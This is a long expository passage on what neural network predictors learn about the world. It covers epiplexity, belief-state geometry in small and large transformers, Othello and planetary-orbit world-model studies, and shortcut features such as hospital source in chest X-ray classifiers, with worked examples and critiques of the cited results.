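Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. The observer describes the data X with a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and has to finish within a time limit T. Writing down the program takes |P| bits. Encoding the data with its help takes a further log₂ 1/P(X) bits, so the best program P* is the one that minimises the expected total,

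|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the best program, S_T = |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure this observer can learn. The remainder, H_T = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

Both quantities depend on the time limit. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and predict the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer whose time grows only as a fixed power of the string's length, nearly every bit counts as random and there is almost no structure to learn.

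Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is an important forerunner of Finzi and colleagues' measure. It measures how much one thing helps a restricted family of models predict another, so a decrypted message can carry more usable information than its encrypted form. Finzi and colleagues also separate structure from randomness, which usable information does not do. Their time limit covers training a model as well as running it.

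### Learning about gliders

In Christiano and colleagues' version of the Game of Life, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people think in terms of objects. A predictor with less computation might have to work in terms of objects, as people do.

Suppose it has to predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead. A short program could get the exact answer by applying the game's rule 1,000 times, but it would be slow. A faster program could exploit patterns that hold together. Blocks stay where they are, oscillators repeat, and gliders travel across the grid. The program would have to recognise each kind of object and contain rules for how fast it moves and what happens when two objects collide. The table compares three programs, with invented figures.

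| Program | Time needed | Length (bits) | Randomness left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the usual share of live cells | short | 100 | 9,000 | 9,100 |
| Track objects and their collisions | moderate | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Apply the rule 1,000 times | long | 400 | 0 | 400 |

An observer with moderate time would choose the second program, so the epiplexity would be 3,000 bits. An observer with plenty of time would choose the third, and the epiplexity would be 400 bits. The more limited observer has to learn more, and it learns about gliders, which don't appear in the rule, since the rule refers only to cells and their neighbours.

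Gliders are coarser than cells in that the cells determine where the gliders are. But a researcher who looked in the predictor for a blurred version of the rule would be looking for the wrong thing. Looking for the objects that people notice might work better, since people can't apply the rule 1,000 times in their heads either. Limited computation could therefore sometimes make a model's variables easier for us to understand.

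Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life behaves this way. Their formal definition of emergence requires that two observers with different time limits need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but that the gap between the amounts they need to predict many steps grows without bound. They tested simpler systems instead, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours.

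In one experiment, transformers were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the networks made no progress and nearly everything counted as random. Rule 54 produces moving objects that collide. The networks kept improving on it as they trained, and epiplexity was high.

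A further test with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with "looped" networks that worked through the intermediate rows. The direct networks did better with little computation, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Past a threshold, the looped networks suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the looped networks had learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

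This is good evidence that a computational limit can change the kind of solution a network learns, not only its precision. But epiplexity counts bits without identifying what they describe, so the idea that the direct networks learned about moving objects remains a plausible guess. Finzi and colleagues also expect such a sudden simplification to be uncommon. With natural data and realistic amounts of compute, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

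A limited predictor may also be unable to keep its beliefs coherent. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is believed to be an example. Finzi and colleagues show that no model restricted to polynomial time can predict such a function's output accurately and also obey Bayes' theorem. Rule 30, a cellular automaton that repeatedly updates a row of cells, is suspected to be one-way. A transformer learned to predict the row after eight steps as well as possible, but when it had to predict the starting row from the result, its predictions never became as good as possible.

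### What a predictor has to work out

Generating data can take less work than predicting it. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to infer who did it from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues built a simple example of this using sequences made from eight symbols, where the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next. The program that produced the sequences only had to look up these probabilities. A transformer was given only some of them, and it learned to use those and estimate the rest by counting what had followed each symbol so far. Epiplexity was higher when the transformer needed both methods than when it needed only one.

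The ideal posterior is a variable of this kind. A predictor that can't observe the state of the process generating its data needs a probability distribution over the possible states, but the process itself doesn't, because it is already in one of them. Researchers have studied such predictors using hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues looked for the ideal posterior in small transformers. One of the processes they used generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer can be in 36 different states of belief, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The transformer kept these distinctions. Distances between its representations followed distances between the ideal posteriors (R² = 0.95) much more closely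 than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation that a fit explains. No single layer contained the whole posterior, so the researchers had to combine the activations from every layer to recover it.

### A different belief on the way to the ideal one

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* examines how a one-layer transformer approximates Bayes' rule when it must process all positions in parallel. In that layer, attention first gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the result at each position separately.

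Attention adds up a contribution from each symbol, and in these networks the contribution hardly depended on what the other symbols were. The researchers therefore proposed that attention starts with the probability of each hidden state before any symbols have arrived, then adds a separate correction for each symbol:

constrained belief = Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S)],

where S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the symbol at position s.

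For example, suppose a machine has two states, A and B. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.75. In state A it emits "a" with probability 0.8 and otherwise "b", and in state B these probabilities are swapped. Before any symbols arrive, A and B are equally likely. The machine then emits "a" twice.

The latest "a", taken alone, raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.30. The earlier "a", taken alone, gives a probability of 0.8 that the machine was in A at that time. It may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, a correction of 0.15. Adding both corrections gives 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.95.

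Bayes' rule begins in the same way, with a probability of 0.65 after the earlier symbol. It then updates that figure, rather than the original 0.5, when the second "a" arrives:

(0.65 × 0.8) / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) = 0.52/0.59 ≈ 0.88.

The difference comes from double counting. State B began with a probability of 0.5. Alone, the earlier "a" lowers this by 0.15 and the later one by 0.30, but both figures are calculated from the full 0.5. Once the earlier "a" has lowered B's probability to 0.35, the later one lowers it by only about 0.23. Adding the separate corrections therefore counts about 0.07 of the reduction twice.

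| Symbols, earliest first | Probability of A from separate corrections | Probability of A from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| b, a | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| a, b | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| b, b | 0.05 | 0.12 |

After a third "a" in a row, the corrections add up to 1.025, which is too large to be a probability, while Bayes' rule gives 0.90. The constrained belief still loses no information in the table, because each sequence has its own constrained value. A fixed curve could therefore convert every value in the middle column into the one on its right. An MLP can learn such a curve because the conversion at each position needs only the value at that position.

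The trained transformers largely behaved as the equation predicts. Their data came from a process with three hidden states, each with its own favoured symbol. In one case, a state persisted with probability 0.7 and emitted its favoured symbol with probability 0.6. The theory predicts that a symbol's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each step into the past, and the attention weights followed this pattern closely. After attention, the geometry of the activations closely matched the constrained beliefs when the favoured symbol had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsened outside that range. After the MLP, the activations were close to the ideal posterior.

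The evidence for these matches is mostly visual. At the first two positions, the vectors that represent the incoming symbols pointed opposite to the direction the theory predicted, and the researchers don't yet understand why.

A stronger test came from processes whose states tend to switch. The influence of past symbols should then alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of weights, learned an incomplete version of the posterior and predicted less well. Adding a second head fixed this, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. This is strong evidence that the architecture had limited which beliefs the network could compute.

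### Treating connected things as separate

The posterior also needs more dimensions as the world gets more complicated. Five independent parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a full posterior varies in 242 dimensions. Tracking each part separately takes only two dimensions per part, or ten in total, and loses nothing if the parts stay independent given the observations.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five such parts. They combined the parts' outputs into a single symbol at each step, so nothing in the input revealed the parts. When the parts were independent, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a full joint posterior would have needed 135.

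They then replaced some symbols with random ones. If an observer doesn't know which symbols are genuine, its beliefs about the five parts should now depend on each other, because each symbol is informative about either all of the parts or none. Separate beliefs can't represent this, so they make predictions less accurate. Even so, at every noise level the transformers first settled on roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

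Here the limited variables are a coarser copy that keeps an estimate for each part but loses the connections between the parts. A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain this, since networks with 480 dimensions available gave similar results. Training seems to find the separate beliefs first and to abandon them only when the loss in accuracy from keeping them is large enough. A network might therefore have variables early in training that it no longer has later.

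A transformer can also carry separate beliefs about parts that affect one another. In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned to predict two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief, although this didn't work well for every process they tried.

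Two results from Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that separate variables in a network may not correspond to separate things in the world. They prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other, so such a description is not evidence that there are two agents. They also found that giving the transformer a coarser record of the agents' behaviour could disrupt the separation between variables and force the transformer to use more dimensions.

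### Larger models and the choice of layer

These transformers were small, and researchers trained and tested them on the same processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt instead. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

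After that, linear probes recovered the ideal posterior with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The language models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters. In most cases, Balcells and colleagues could extract better predictions from the intermediate activations than the model gave in its output.

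A probe can therefore find something close to the ideal posterior in a model that doesn't make full use of it. To know what the model will predict, we need the less accurate quantity that reaches its output. The probe results may also be inflated, since the probes still did surprisingly well in most of the process families when the input sequences contained only short-range patterns or none.

Experiments that changed the activations suggest looking in the last third of the layers for the quantity the model uses to make predictions. Probes often worked well from the early or middle layers onwards, but replacing the represented posterior with a different one affected predictions most when it was done in the last third. Later layers tended to erase changes made too early and restore the original prediction.

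The choice of layer therefore depends on the question. In the two-state example, a probe placed after attention might find 0.95 and one placed after the MLP 0.88, and both could accurately report what the network has computed at that point. If the network uses the second value for its prediction, that value is its belief in the sense used here. The last layer isn't always the right choice, because the network may have discarded information there that it doesn't need for the next symbol. For the process with 36 states of belief, a researcher who looked only at the last layer would have underestimated how much information the transformer represented.

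### What would settle the question

A high probe score can't show whether a large model holds the ideal posterior or a constrained version of it. A straight-line fit from the constrained belief to the ideal one has an R² of about 0.99 on the four sequences in the table, weighted by how often they occur, so a network that contained only the constrained belief would pass most tests for the ideal posterior.

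Researchers could instead choose sequences on which the candidates lead to different predictions. After three "a"s in a row, a model that used Bayes' rule would give a fourth "a" a probability of about 62%, while one that acted on the uncorrected total of 1.025 would give it about 66%. Researchers can read a model's output probabilities exactly, so they could detect this difference. They could then change the internal variable and check which calculation the output follows. They would also need to check predictions several symbols ahead, because the ideal posterior contains the prediction for the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues found that they could alter beliefs without altering the next-symbol prediction, but they haven't established whether such changes affect later predictions.

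Researchers can also vary the amount of computation, by comparing models of different depths or letting the same model write out intermediate steps. If a model's variables are coarser copies of the world's, more computation should make them more precise. If they are different variables, the model may switch to others once it has enough computation, as seems to have happened with rule 54. In that case, a probe trained on the model's immediate answers might fail when the same model reasons step by step.

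Such experiments are possible only when researchers know the process that produced the data. They don't know the process that produced ordinary text, so any conclusion about how a large model represents the subjects people care about must rest on an analogy with artificial cases. The 40 processes in the language-model study are also a favourable sample, since the researchers chose them partly because the models could predict them well.

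## Whether accurate prediction brings the true variables: tests in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers know the true state because they wrote the program that produces it. They can train a network until it predicts the simulation well, then check whether it uses that state. If networks that predict accurately tend to learn the world's true variables, as the convergence argument suggests, they should do so in these simulations, where the worlds are simple and data are plentiful.

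In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict accurately also use the true state of the world, using planetary orbits, movement along a line and the board game Othello. The networks predicted almost perfectly, but when they learned new tasks from a few examples, they didn't generalise as if they were using the true state. Earlier experiments had suggested that a network trained on Othello moves does keep track of the board.

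### The inductive bias probe

A learner that has seen only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned how a world works should guess in ways that fit that world. Their "inductive bias probe" checks this from the network's answers and, unlike the probes discussed so far, doesn't read activations.

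Their simplest world is a line of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" at each step. The network receives only the calls, and the true state is the pad the frog is on. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both take it to the second.

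After training a network to predict the next call, the researchers toss a coin to label each pad 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the frog's final pad, and ask it to label new sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time. If φ(x) is the state after sequence x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer, the two measures are

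respecting state = Pr(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Vafa and colleagues measure how well a network respects state and how well it distinguishes states, and rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that answered "1" to every input would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish states at all.

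### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of each star and its planets at regular intervals. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was lower than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 a hundred steps ahead.

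In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of these quantities as the target. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses at distance r. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions followed. Five samples gave five different formulas, including

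F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that could see the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The reliance on heuristics is plausible, but the formulas are weak evidence for the claim about different laws. The value of cos(cos(2.19m₁)) lies between 0.54 and 1 for any m₁, while the pull of a given star varies by a factor of nearly 20,000 between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A formula that varies so little mostly shows that the search found nothing simple that fits. The five samples were also random draws from one test set, so the formula could change from sample to sample even if the network did the same thing throughout. The results do show that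 the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law.

A network could also predict orbits well from data that don't determine the forces. The force on a small planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its path, so the planet's positions don't reveal it. To answer this objection, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around their common centre reveals both masses. They also made the fine-tuning easier by providing two correct force values from every test orbit. The network still predicted the forces badly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

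### Lily pads and Othello boards

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time, and always on the line of five positions. The table gives the inductive bias scores for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

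| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number grew. The transformer consistently did worse than the other kinds of network. On Othello, pretraining left the transformer's first score almost unchanged and lowered its second.

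But pretraining evidently taught the transformer something about the board. When it was fine-tuned to judge whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining. It also did better on two other questions about where the discs were.

The Othello scores are therefore hard to interpret. Because the labels are random, a network can distinguish states well by giving haphazard outputs for boards it hasn't seen. A network that represented every disc correctly would get a low score if it gave similar outputs for similar boards. Similar boards were probably common in this test, because all the games reordered the same ten opening moves.

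Vafa and colleagues report that their measures correlate with success on the three questions about discs. They divide the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing state, and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 without signs. When calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, with and without pretraining, the correlations with accuracy are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. One network without pretraining dominates the result because its ratio is about 23 and no other exceeds 5. These correlations are poor evidence that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks.

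### A bias towards legal moves

If the networks don't generalise from the true state, they might generalise from something coarser. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated the "distinguishing state" score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones. Every kind of network scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves, on both Othello and the line.

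The gap could also arise because states that allow the same moves tend to be alike in other ways. On the line of five positions, the three in the middle allow the same moves. Pairs of these are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs that allow different moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that knew the exact position and gave similar answers for nearby positions could produce the same gap.

Another experiment supports the idea more directly. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to output the whole board. Even when the network got some squares wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

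### The board inside the network

The older evidence came from networks' internal activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello games and then trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Non-linear probes recovered the board with high accuracy, but linear ones did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

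The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variables. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were highly accurate, and edits along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board even from a transformer with one layer.

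By the use criterion for beliefs, the edits are strong evidence that the network relies on a board when it predicts moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether it also relies on that board when it learns a new task. The edits don't establish this, because fine-tuning can fit a few new examples using other features that are easier to use, even if the network has an accurate variable that affects its output on the original task.

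Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain why some of the board is easier for a new output to use than the rest. They compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. Probes read the relevant squares better in every layer, and the difference grew towards the end of the network. A new output normally reads from the last layer, so it would start where that difference is largest.

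To find out why the network represents the irrelevant squares, Rofin and colleagues repeated its training and divided each update into three parts. The first came from predicting the next move. The second came from later predictions that used the representation at the current point in the game. The third came from predictions that didn't use this representation but trained the same weights, which the network applies at every point in the game. For the irrelevant squares, the first part was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The total of all three parts was positive, between 4.4 and 10.1, compared with 12.1 to 19.1 for the relevant squares. The network therefore learned the whole board, but some squares less robustly than others.

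Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello network, while *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that the network updates a board and then uses it to find legal moves. Both descriptions could be accurate if many narrow rules do the updating. One rule might flip a disc on a particular square when certain neighbouring squares are occupied, and others might cover other squares. The resulting board would usually be right, but would be wrong where no rule applied.

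### Changing what the orbit model learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the orbit model's failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the best linear fit from the network's codes for these symbols to the coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity. That seems too strong, because the same network predicts positions very accurately and might construct a better map in later layers.

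They then trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network's long forecasts more robust to its own small errors. Gravitational force still did not emerge clearly until they limited how many past positions the network received as input.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape and direction of the orbit |
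|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. With 100, it represented the force less precisely and instead represented the ellipse that the planet follows, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The network given 100 positions still made better forecasts, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

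However, Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by having every planet orbit a star of the same mass, so the pull on a planet depended only on its position and the network never had to infer a mass. They also looked for force with linear probes, so their results don't establish that the two-position network would use force to learn a new task.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the division into bins but changed the training. They trained one transformer to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant as the planet orbits. This reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 on average, although results without the extra task varied widely between training runs. Forecasts improved in all five runs of a larger comparison.

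More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. In a network that used positions relative to the star, adding a module that calculated the bodies' positions and velocities relative to each other reduced the forecasting error from 0.20 to 0.06. But the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more, by 0.61 instead of 0.45 on the researchers' scale.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force measurements per orbit. Their best configuration combined positions relative to the star with an extra task of predicting how the network's own representation would change as the planet moved. Its predicted force arrows had an average cosine of 0.544 with the true direction, up from 0.337 for the plain network. A perfect prediction would always point straight at the star and score 1, while a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an arrow about 57 degrees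 off. This result comes from one pretraining run, and it tests only part of Newton's law, since the direction of the force does not depend on either mass.

The result was more encouraging for a simpler physical system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a transformer trained on oscillator data computes the matrix exponential, which physicists use to calculate exactly how the oscillator's position and velocity change from one moment to the next.

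### When the variables don't match

The ellipse in Liu and colleagues' network describes the world as accurately as the force does. Given the star's mass, we can work out a planet's ellipse from its position and velocity, and its velocity from its position, ellipse and direction of travel. The network's variables therefore differ from Newton's but are not mistaken, unlike the wet-street model's 0.96 or the hidden cause wrongly attributed to the two copied bits. "Mine" and "yours" in Othello are not mistaken either, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate them into black and white.

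Which true variables a network uses can still affect its forecasts. Suppose a collision knocks a planet into a new orbit. A network that calculates the next step from the last two positions can forecast correctly again after only two new observations. One that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions may keep mixing the old orbit with the new one for much longer. Someone who assumed that an accurate predictor must be using Newton's laws would wrongly predict what this second network does after a collision, because they would need to know that it fits an ellipse.

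Sometimes the observations don't determine which state the network should represent. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on games with different sets of rules, where the same moves can be legal under two sets but produce different boards. A good predictor has to take both boards into account. But editing the representation of either board affected predictions for the standard game about equally, which suggests that the network used a single representation for both. A researcher who tested only for the standard board would get an incomplete account of that representation.

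The inductive bias probe tests one proposed state at a time, so, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, a poor score doesn't show what the network uses instead. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so its answers afterwards are only indirect evidence about the variables it had before. Researchers could learn more by fine-tuning an Othello network to answer a new question, such as which player has more discs, and then editing its internal representation of the board. If the answer stayed the same, the network would be answering without using that representation. If the answer changed, the network would be using it, and any mistakes would have to come from errors in the representation or in how the network counts the discs.

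## Shortcut features: variables that belong to the dataset

Datasets of real images and text contain regularities that come from how people gathered them. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Grass is a shortcut feature here, because it predicts the answer in the training data but not everywhere the network is meant to work.

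*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Unlike an overfitted network, a network that uses a shortcut does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. It fails only when the source changes.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified by position, and when position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing. People would classify by shape, but position and the number of white pixels also separate the training pictures, so nothing in them shows which rule the researchers intended. The researchers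 accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

It is therefore unclear whether the mistake lies in the training or in the data. If a network relies on position more than its data justify, its beliefs differ from the ideal posterior even on its own dataset, and better training could correct them. But a network can also resemble the wet-street model, which learned its data correctly and went wrong only because the data didn't represent the new town.

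### Two hospitals

Suppose a network is trained to detect a lung disease using equal numbers of scans from two hospitals. The disease is present in 40% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a visible sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it. The hospitals use different scanners, so the network can identify which hospital a scan comes from.

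When the sign is present, the probability of disease at A is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73,

and at B it is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04/0.23 ≈ 0.17.

The scanner has no effect on anyone's lungs, but a network that did not use it would have to predict the same probability, 0.54, at both hospitals. This would make its predictions worse by an average of about 0.10 bits per scan. Training therefore pushes the network to represent the hospital, and that representation is accurate about the dataset.

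A third hospital, C, then starts using the network. It has the same scanner as A but the same disease rate as B.

| Scan with the sign from | Correct probability | Network that uses the scanner | Network that ignores the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Hospital B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Hospital C | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Removing the shortcut would bring the network's output closer to the right answer at C, but 0.54 is still far too high. Getting to 0.17 requires C's disease rate, which the network can't learn from more scans from A and B. Training on many hospitals would help if their scanners and disease rates varied independently, because the scanner would then no longer predict the disease.

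A researcher who found the scanner variable in the network's activations could reasonably name it "hospital A", "A's type of scanner" or "high disease rate", since all three names fit every training scan. At C, only "A's type of scanner" still fits, but that name doesn't explain why the variable affects the diagnosis. The network treats these patients as members of a group in which 40% are ill. A useful description has to include both what activates the variable and what the network infers from it.

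The researcher could test this description by switching the variable from A to B and leaving the sign alone. The output should fall from 0.73 to 0.17. In log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), that is a change of 2.54. Removing the sign instead would change the log odds by 2.77, so the scanner has almost as much influence as the medical evidence.

### Chest X-rays

Something similar happened with real X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

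They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals, but ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on each hospital's data alone. Combining the data had mainly helped the network tell the hospitals apart.

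In Indiana, the combined network's AUC fell to 0.815, but the networks trained on a single hospital scored even lower, at 0.725 and 0.756, so the drop doesn't show that the shortcut did any harm there. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

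| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the two hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data from there included only 39 cases, but the pattern was the same whichever hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia.

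The two-hospital example can't fully explain the lower AUCs in Indiana. At hospital C, the network's probabilities are too high, but every scan gets the same increase in log odds, so the order of the scans and the AUC stay the same. Perhaps the networks treated some Indiana X-rays as Mount Sinai's and others as the NIH's, which would have changed the order. Or they may have learned less about lungs because the hospital was such an easy clue, which would be a mistake even about their own dataset.

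Later accounts of this study, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, often mention a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and the token strongly influenced it. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. So covering the token would not have removed the information, and "token detector" would have been too narrow a name for the variable. Because this was a separate network, the result doesn't show which of these clues the pneumonia networks used.

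Some of the difference between the hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A network trained on these labels partly learns how each hospital's reports were turned into labels, so its output is closer to the probability of a positive label than to the probability of pneumonia.

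### When the data cannot separate disease from source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

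In the two-hospital example, the data determine the correct probability for every combination of scanner and sign. Here, the dataset has no infected patients from the NIH, so it can't determine what a network should conclude about one. A network that uses only the source and one that uses only the lungs could both fit all the data. The network's design and training determine which of the two the researchers get.

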